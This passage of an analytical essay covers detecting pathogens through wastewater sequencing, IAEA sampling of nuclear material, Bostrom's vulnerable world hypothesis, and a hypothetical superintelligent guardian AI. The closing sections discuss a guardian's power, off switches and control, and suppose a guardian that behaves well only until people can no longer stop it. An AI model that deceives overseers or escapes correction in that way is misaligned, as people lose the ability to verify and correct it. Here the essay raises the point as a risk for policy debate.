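*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, compared sequencing data with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. It used 481 samples from four earlier studies and looked for 11 known human viruses. A statistical model estimated r, the share of all reads that would come from a virus if 1% of the population caught it in a week.

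They counted a virus as detected once it had produced 100 reads in total. Each week's reads from the virus are roughly proportional to that week's new infections, so the total so far is proportional to everyone infected so far. If c is the share of the population infected by the time of detection, the laboratory needs about

n = (100 / r) × (1% / c)

reads a week. In the study with the most favourable data for SARS-CoV-2, r was about 2.4 × 10^−7. Detection at 1% infected would then take about 420 million reads a week, close to the 430 million that Grimm and colleagues calculated. In the least favourable study, r was about 600 times smaller, and the requirement was 260 billion.

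They also estimated the yearly cost of processing and sequencing weekly samples at one site. The columns show the estimates from three American studies, named after their lead authors.

| Virus and method | Share infected at detection | Crits-Christoph | Rothman | Spurbeck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | 1% | $86,800 | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, untargeted | 0.01% | $144,000 | $141,000 | $5.91 million |
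| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2, with panel | 1% | $69,100 | $101,000 | – |
| SARS-CoV-2, with panel | 0.01% | $69,100 | $287,000 | – |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it causes stomach infections and reaches sewage in large amounts. Results still differ between studies after allowing for infection rates, and Grimm and colleagues attribute these differences to the sewers and laboratory methods.

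The "panel" in the last two rows is a set of molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of about 40 respiratory viruses before sequencing. It makes detection much cheaper, but it again relies on a list of viruses chosen in advance. Its effect on a virus outside the panel was unpredictable. Estimated norovirus levels fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what CASPER could detect with its billion read pairs a week, if each pair counts as one read. At the sensitivity of Crits-Christoph's study, a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would reach 100 reads when about 0.4% of the population had caught it. At the sensitivity of Rothman's, the figure would be about 1.7%, and at that of Spurbeck's, the whole population would catch the virus before it reached 100 reads. CASPER's own methods may do better or worse than any of these. CASPER can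 find a single measles case because a few distinctive reads are enough to recognise a known virus, but an unknown virus has no reference genome to match.

Finding no reads from a virus is also some evidence that few people have caught it. If the expected number of reads is 3, the chance of getting none is e^(−3), or about 5%. At the sensitivity of Crits-Christoph's study, a billion reads would include about 240 from SARS-CoV-2 if 1% of people caught it that week. Finding none would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, that more than about 1 person in 8,000 had caught it that week. At the sensitivity of Spurbeck's study, finding none in a billion reads wouldn't rule out even 5% of people having caught it. For an unknown virus, nobody knows which study's sensitivity is closer, so finding no reads can't support a precise claim that no epidemic has begun.

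### Sensitivity and speed

An epidemic keeps growing while the laboratory works. If a sample is positive once θ people have been infected, infections double every T days, and the analysis takes d days, the number infected when the alarm is raised is

θ × 2^(d/T)

Suppose a virus spreads in a city of a million people, infections double every three days, and the threshold is 1,000 infections, or 0.1% of the population.

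| Delay for analysis | Infected at the alarm | With half the threshold | With half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 81,000 | 40,000 | 9,000 |
| 7 days | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,200 |
| 5 days | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 3 days | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

Halving the threshold brings the alarm forward by one doubling time, here three days. Halving the delay brings it forward by half the delay, which is a bigger gain whenever the delay is more than twice the doubling time, or six days for this virus. At the 19-day delay of the first measles detection, halving the delay would gain far more time than halving the threshold. If SecureBio reaches five days, halving the threshold would gain slightly more.

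Halving the threshold doubles the number of reads needed, but large sequencing machines are cheaper per read. In Grimm and colleagues' most favourable estimates for SARS-CoV-2, each halving of the threshold from 1% down to 0.01% raises the cost by about 50% on average.

These delays start when someone collects the sample. With weekly sampling, a virus that passes the threshold just after one collection goes unseen for almost a week, during which the number of people infected would grow up to fivefold. Sampling every day would remove most of that wait, even if the analysis took just as long.

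### What monitoring can miss

Slow infections without early symptoms are the main reason to monitor people who don't feel ill. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Sequencing doesn't depend on symptoms, but a slow rise in infections is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Some long-lasting infections also leave little trace in sewage. Grimm and colleagues found no reads from several viruses that cause such infections, including hepatitis C, in at least two of the four studies.

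Some respiratory viruses are scarce in wastewater too. Untargeted sequencing in those studies found no influenza A, although CASPER's much deeper sequencing does detect it. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* therefore proposes nasal swabs as a complement, since many of these viruses are easy to find in the noses of infected people. By March 2026 the Boston programme had collected more than 16,000 swabs, which the laboratory pools before sequencing. If 0.1% of people carry a virus, the formula for repeated tries gives 1,000 swabs from a fair sample a 63% chance of including at least one carrier. The team has also studied monitoring donated blood.

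A network that covers 4% of a country will probably not cover the place where an outbreak starts. If a virus reaches the first monitored city ten doublings after it began spreading elsewhere, the original outbreak may be about 1,000 times larger than the one that triggers the alarm. Samples from aircraft toilets could help, because they come from travellers. In a preliminary comparison, SecureBio and its partners found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads from aircraft waste than from city sewage.

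False alarms become more likely as a system looks for more things. If software tracked a billion k-mers and one in a million appeared to grow by chance, it would flag 1,000 of them in every round. Requiring the same k-mer to grow at two sites would reduce this to one false alarm in 1,000 rounds if the sites' errors were independent. But harmless viruses also have seasons and can spread in many cities at once.

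*A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes a real signal that turned out not to be an outbreak. During the 2026 football World Cup, the company Biobot monitored wastewater from about 14 million people in the United States with a panel for more than 3,000 viruses. One site repeatedly showed rubella. The amount stayed flat, whereas with a spreading infection it should have risen or fallen, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratories. A company in the area made rubella products, so the investigators concluded that the virus had probably come from a research facility. They couldn't fully confirm this because they had no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

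Biobot reported worrying detections to its partners in less than 12 hours on average, but health departments then asked how confident they should be in a weak signal and what to tell the public. Their caution is understandable, because if a dangerous new virus appears once in 20 years and a system raises one false alarm a month, officials will see about 240 false alarms for each real detection.

### Responding to an unknown pathogen

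Early warning has already prevented disease when a remedy was ready. In 2013 Israel's monitoring programme found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat. Health officials quickly gave the population an oral vaccine and eliminated the virus before any child was paralysed, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium.

A new virus has no vaccine. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In the example above, the 5,000 infections at the time of the alarm would grow to a million in about 23 days if nothing slowed the spread. People would therefore need measures that work before anyone understands the virus.

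Isolation and travel restrictions are the traditional measures that work without a list of known pathogens. For diseases that spread through the air, cleaner indoor air and protective equipment such as respirators, which filter what people breathe, also work without one. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If clean air prevents 40% of those infections, the number falls to 1.8, and the epidemic still grows. If respirators then prevent half of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone, which is the usual argument for layered defence.

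Clean air can also help before the alarm, because equipment that runs all the time slows an epidemic nobody has noticed. If people pass on the infection five days after catching it, reducing the number each person infects from 3 to 1.8 lengthens the doubling time from 3.2 to 5.9 days. If the alarm comes seven days after infections reach the detection threshold of 1,000, about 2,300 people would be infected by then instead of 4,700.

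Several organisations are working on such measures. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity studies far-UVC (a short-wavelength ultraviolet light) and glycol vapours, both of which can disable microbes in the air. It also helps plan stockpiles. A new $500 million fund called Intercept aims to end respiratory infections. Unlike screening DNA orders against lists of known hazards, none of these measures requires anyone to name the pathogen.

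It is uncertain how much far-UVC and respirators would reduce infections across a whole city, since people also infect each other at home, at meals and in other places where they don't wear respirators. Far-UVC would need to be safe for people who are exposed to it for years, and respirators have to be stockpiled in advance because every country will want them at once during a pandemic. Clean air would also do little against a virus like HIV, which spreads through sex and blood.

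## Nuclear inspections and proposals for a global guardian

Wastewater monitoring can raise an alarm only after a pathogen has begun to spread. Nuclear inspectors try to act earlier, by tracking the plutonium and uranium that a bomb requires. The IAEA does this under safeguards agreements with states. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 on-site checks across 191 states, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

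Inspectors don't have time to measure every container of nuclear material, so they check a random sample. A sample can be enough because a bomb usually requires the contents of several containers.

### How many containers to check

Suppose a plant has N similar containers, and a state would have to empty r of them to get enough material for a bomb. If inspectors pick n containers at random, any particular empty one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All r escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the agency is willing to accept, and solving for n gives the rule that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, attribute to the IAEA:

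n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

For a plant with 1,000 containers, the results are:

| Containers emptied | To inspect, if β is 5% | To inspect, if β is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 500 |
| 10 | 259 | 67 |
| 100 | 30 | 7 |

If one container held enough material for a bomb, inspectors would have to check almost all of them, but if a bomb takes a hundred containers, 30 checks give the same assurance. The defender's disadvantage therefore shrinks as an attack requires more pieces. With so few checks, inspectors can't claim that nothing is missing, only that they would probably have noticed the loss of enough material for a bomb.

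The rule is an approximation because it treats the empty containers as independent. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula requires the same number of checks or up to three fewer. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency accepts a higher β for states it considers more credible and for less sensitive plants. Even a β of 50% can deter a state that expects repeated inspections. If the containers stay empty, the chance that five independent inspections all miss them is only about 3%, but the state may have built its bomb by then.

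A state can also take a little material from many containers. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms, the state could empty ten of them, take half the contents of 20, or take 1% from all 1,000. In the second case inspectors need to check only 140 containers, but they need an instrument that can detect a half-empty one. In the third case they could detect the theft by checking any one container, but only with an instrument that can measure a 1% shortfall. Lee and colleagues explain that the agency therefore combines quick checks for large losses with more precise measurements for small ones.

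Real containers also differ in how much they hold. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a plant operator who steals enough for a bomb by emptying as few containers as possible. If eight of the containers held a full kilogram each, he would need to empty only those eight, and inspectors would have to check 313 containers instead of 259.

### Material that nobody has declared

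Sampling requires a list of containers, which the inspected state supplies. That list leaves out anything held in a secret plant. The agency looks for secret plants in other ways, such as by studying satellite images. In states that have accepted an agreement called the Additional Protocol, it can also use its access to more places and information.

If this evidence is good enough, the agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to an EU statement (2026), the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had the necessary agreements. In its summary for 2024, the IAEA reported that it could draw no conclusion at all for 15 states with an outdated version of a simplified agreement, which it regards as a weakness in the system.

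The evidence for the broader conclusion is weaker than its universal wording suggests. A report by the IAEA (2025) uses the phrase "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the agency would be to find indications of a secret programme if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 5% chance of hiding a programme and that the agency would notice signs of it 80% of the time. Finding no signs lowers the chance to about 1%. That is reassuring about one state, but if the same chance applied independently to all 75, there would be a 54% chance that at least one was hiding a programme.

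Iran shows how long such questions can take to settle. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Two decades later, Iran still hadn't given a technically credible explanation for the nuclear material there. In June 2025, when Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the head of the IAEA said the agency couldn't provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

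Since then, inspectors have lost track of declared material too. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. As of November 2026, the IAEA didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Sampling requires access to the sites, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran hasn't let inspectors into any of the bombed sites and that nobody has verified the enriched uranium since the attacks.

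### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Safeguards are possible because a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is difficult to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments couldn't remove all these materials from circulation or keep the method secret for long, and even a few people willing to use it could destroy many cities.

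Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have many different motives, including a few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade.

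He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few individuals or small groups are likely to cause it.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful states gain both the ability to devastate civilisation and a strong incentive to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe.
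- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a catastrophe by accident.

A single example would prove that Bostrom's urn of possible technologies contains a black ball, but that example would be a working method of devastating civilisation, which nobody could safely demonstrate. Disproving the claim would require showing that no possible technology is a black ball. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

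The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also worries that focusing on unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. His objection to claims about a trend is fair, but it applies less to Bostrom's hypothesis, because a discovery like Szilard's imaginary one would appear suddenly, with no sign of it in earlier data.

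Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Delaying the most dangerous technologies until defences are ready can help, but only for a while. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or thousands. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 1,000, halving the number of willing people makes a difference in only about a tenth of cases.

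Bostrom concludes that a general solution requires both extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. Policing addresses Type 1, while preventing Types 2a and 2b requires states to cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Neither measure reliably prevents a Type 0 catastrophe, since by his definition even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

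Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. The name comes from an 18th-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software would interpret the recordings as they arrive. If the software detected something suspicious, an officer would look at the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

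Such a system watches people instead of looking for particular threats, so it might stop an attack that nobody had thought of. But the software still has to recognise suspicious behaviour. In Szilard's world, someone carrying a battery and a piece of glass would have looked harmless until the police learned what those items could be used for. Bostrom acknowledges that stopping an attack would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether police can tell them apart from permitted activities.

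### Eight million false alarms

Even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and the software classifies both plotters and innocent people correctly 99.9% of the time. On average, it would flag 999 of the plotters, but also 0.1% of everyone else, or about 8 million people. Only about one alarm in 8,000 would be real. If the software ran every day and each alarm took an hour to investigate, a million officers would have to work eight hours a day just on the false alarms.

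Further tests can greatly reduce this number. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 8,000 innocent people would fail both, and a third such test would leave about eight. But in practice, errors are often related. For example, a farmer who buys a lot of fertiliser or a scientist who works with viruses may fail every test.

Missed plotters are a more serious problem if one successful plot is enough. With a single test, the chance of missing at least one of the 1,000 plotters is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If the police act only when all three tests flag someone, the chance rises to about 95%, because any of the tests could clear a plotter. The police could act on any one alarm instead, but they would have about 24 million false alarms. To catch all 1,000 plotters with 99% probability, the system would have to miss no more than about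 one plotter in 100,000.

Both problems are smaller when an attack needs many people or scarce equipment. The rule for checking containers also applies to conspirators. If a plot needs ten people and the police have a 26% chance of noticing each of them, independently of the others, they have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. If only 100,000 people have access to the necessary equipment, a test that is right 99.9% of the time produces 100 false alarms instead of 8 million. Bostrom suggests such measures for biology, including background checks for some laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. He warns that these measures protect against only some of the possible black balls.

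### A superintelligent guardian

An AI far more capable than any human might do better than police officers with cameras. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers. It would protect people from dangerous technologies and delay the development of much more powerful AI until people understood it better. The best case is a guardian that is both superintelligent and aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intended.

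Such a guardian could change what it defends. The designers of seL4 removed whole classes of attack by building a small kernel, and a guardian could similarly redesign laboratories, power grids and buildings so that fewer things could go wrong. Vaccinating people, as in Nielsen's example, also makes them easier to defend.

A guardian could also search for dangerous technologies before anyone else found them. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to destroy civilisation, and the guardian has found and blocked 990. An attacker, an accident or a natural event could still set off one of the other ten. A group that picked one of the 1,000 methods at random, and was able to carry it out, would have a 1% chance of success. If 1,000 groups each tried independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The guardian would therefore also have to limit the number of serious attempts, for example by controlling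 enriched uranium, DNA synthesis and the computer chips needed to build a rival AI.

If prevention failed, a fast response could limit the damage. In the earlier example of a virus that doubles every three days, 5,000 infections at the time of the alarm become 640,000 after three weeks but only 6,300 after one day. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough for a fast response, because someone would have to install air filters and stockpile respirators beforehand.

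The infinite attack surface that Yampolskiy describes doesn't rule out such a guardian, because one measure can block infinitely many attacks, as a garrison on a border does. But the guardian would have to know that its measures covered every possible attack, and there are several reasons to doubt that it could know this.

Unknown physics is one of them. A guardian can't test every possible arrangement of matter and energy, and if an untested one triggered vacuum decay, the guardian would have no way to respond. It could avoid much of this danger by forbidding experiments that go beyond what nature has already done many times, the standard that physicists applied to particle colliders. The ban would also rule out some useful technologies, and it would depend on the guardian noticing every way in which a new experiment differed from nature.

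### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes that nobody can predict faster than by going through every step. His best-known example, rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. At each step, every cell changes colour according to a fixed rule:

1. Check whether the cell's left neighbour is black.
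2. Check whether the cell itself or its right neighbour, or both, are black.
3. If exactly one of these two answers is yes, the cell becomes black. Otherwise it becomes white.

The middle cell is black at the start, black after one step, white after two and black after three. The sequence continues without any obvious pattern, and Wolfram conjectured that you can't find the cell's colour after a million steps much faster than by working through them all. If the effects of a new technology on society or the climate were like this, even a superintelligence couldn't always know in advance whether to allow it, because the effects might happen before it finished calculating them.

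However, irreducibility doesn't rule out every guarantee. In rule 30, a cell can change only if it or one of its neighbours is black, so the black region spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction. A cell 1,000 places from the middle is therefore certain to stay white for the first 999 steps. This is a proof by invariant, like the one showing that a program stayed inside its array. A guardian could use such limits by testing a technology in an isolated place and expanding the test slowly. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting how the air will move. The argument from irreducibility is strongest where effects spread quickly and nobody can contain them.

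### Rivals and errors

Rival AIs pose a different problem. A guardian that searches much better than its rivals can find most of what they find. Against an equal, it may be in the position of the software defender who found 99% of the flaws and still expected the attacker to have ten that he had missed. Otto and SammyDMartin argued that obeying the law would put it at a further disadvantage. A guardian could avoid this by preventing any rival from reaching its level, but it would have to be first, and it would need authority over everyone who might build a rival, and people fear a guardian because of these powers.

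The guardian could also be wrong, as the LessWrong essay on whether alignment is enough warned. An ordinary institution's mistakes often stay local, but if a guardian ran the laboratories, the power grids and the police, one flaw in its goals or reasoning would make every layer of defence fail together. Several independent guardians could check one another, but they might share a flaw if developers trained them in the same way, and if they disagreed they might become the rivals that a single guardian was meant to prevent.

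Whether to accept this risk depends partly on the time horizon. As an invented example, suppose that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without a guardian and 1 in 100,000 with a good one, but that there is a 5% chance that the guardian itself causes a catastrophe soon after people hand over power. Over 20 years, the total risk is 2% without the guardian and 5% with it. The two are equal after about 52 years, and over a century the risk is 9.5% without the guardian and 5.1% with it.

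Even someone who cares about the next century might prefer to wait. Each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research reduces the 5% by more than that. If the yearly risk were higher, the reasonable delay would be shorter. Supporters and opponents of a guardian therefore disagree partly about numbers that nobody has measured.

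### Liberty and abuse of power

Many people would object to a guardian even if it worked as intended. A person under constant observation has little privacy and may avoid lawful activities that could look suspicious. Surveillance can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce if it makes more people angry enough to want revenge. Whoever controls the system could use it against political opponents. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might itself be an existential catastrophe, since it could permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential.

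Bostrom doesn't try to refute these objections. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of preventive policing and global governance, and warns readers not to infer that the arguments against them are weak. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. That leaves open whether that much surveillance is necessary, which depends on whether the hypothesis is true and whether less intrusive measures would be enough. In his Panopticon, AI software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse, and the software hides faces and names unless they are needed for an investigation. These protections would work better against abuse by individual officers than against abuse by the government.

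Nuclear safeguards are much less intrusive, because inspectors track nuclear material and don't monitor most people. Even so, a state may fear that inspections will help its enemies. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the United States was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learned confidential. A global guardian would know far more about every state than the IAEA does, so it would need stronger guarantees about who could use that information.

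An aligned superintelligence might provide some safeguards. It could analyse recordings without showing them to anyone, ignore everything except preparations for mass destruction, and refuse orders to spy on dissidents. But people would have to verify that it did so, and someone would have to decide what it should prohibit. Without an off switch, people couldn't correct the guardian's mistakes. But any person or government that controlled the switch would have power over everyone the guardian protects, and would be an obvious target for an attacker. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch would reduce that danger, but it would also make the guardian harder to stop in an emergency.

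### Zero risk and low risk

No guardian could prove that the risk of catastrophe was zero unless someone had a complete and correct description of every threat. A low risk is a more realistic goal, but how low it needs to be depends on how long it has to last. If the yearly risk is constant, humanity's chances of survival are:

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
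| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough for a few centuries, but it leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. As with layers of defence, steady improvement would limit the total risk. If a guardian started with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and halved it every century, the total risk would stay below about 2%, however long humanity lasted.

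People couldn't confirm such a low risk from the guardian's record alone. Under the formula used for human extinction, they would need about 23,000 years without a catastrophe to bound a constant yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, at the 10% level. Fifty safe years would give a bound of only about 1 in 22. Smaller failures, such as an outbreak that the guardian detected late or a laboratory that it failed to inspect, would be more frequent and would provide evidence much sooner. But they would provide little evidence about the risk from an unprecedented threat, or from a guardian that behaved well only until people could no longer stop it.
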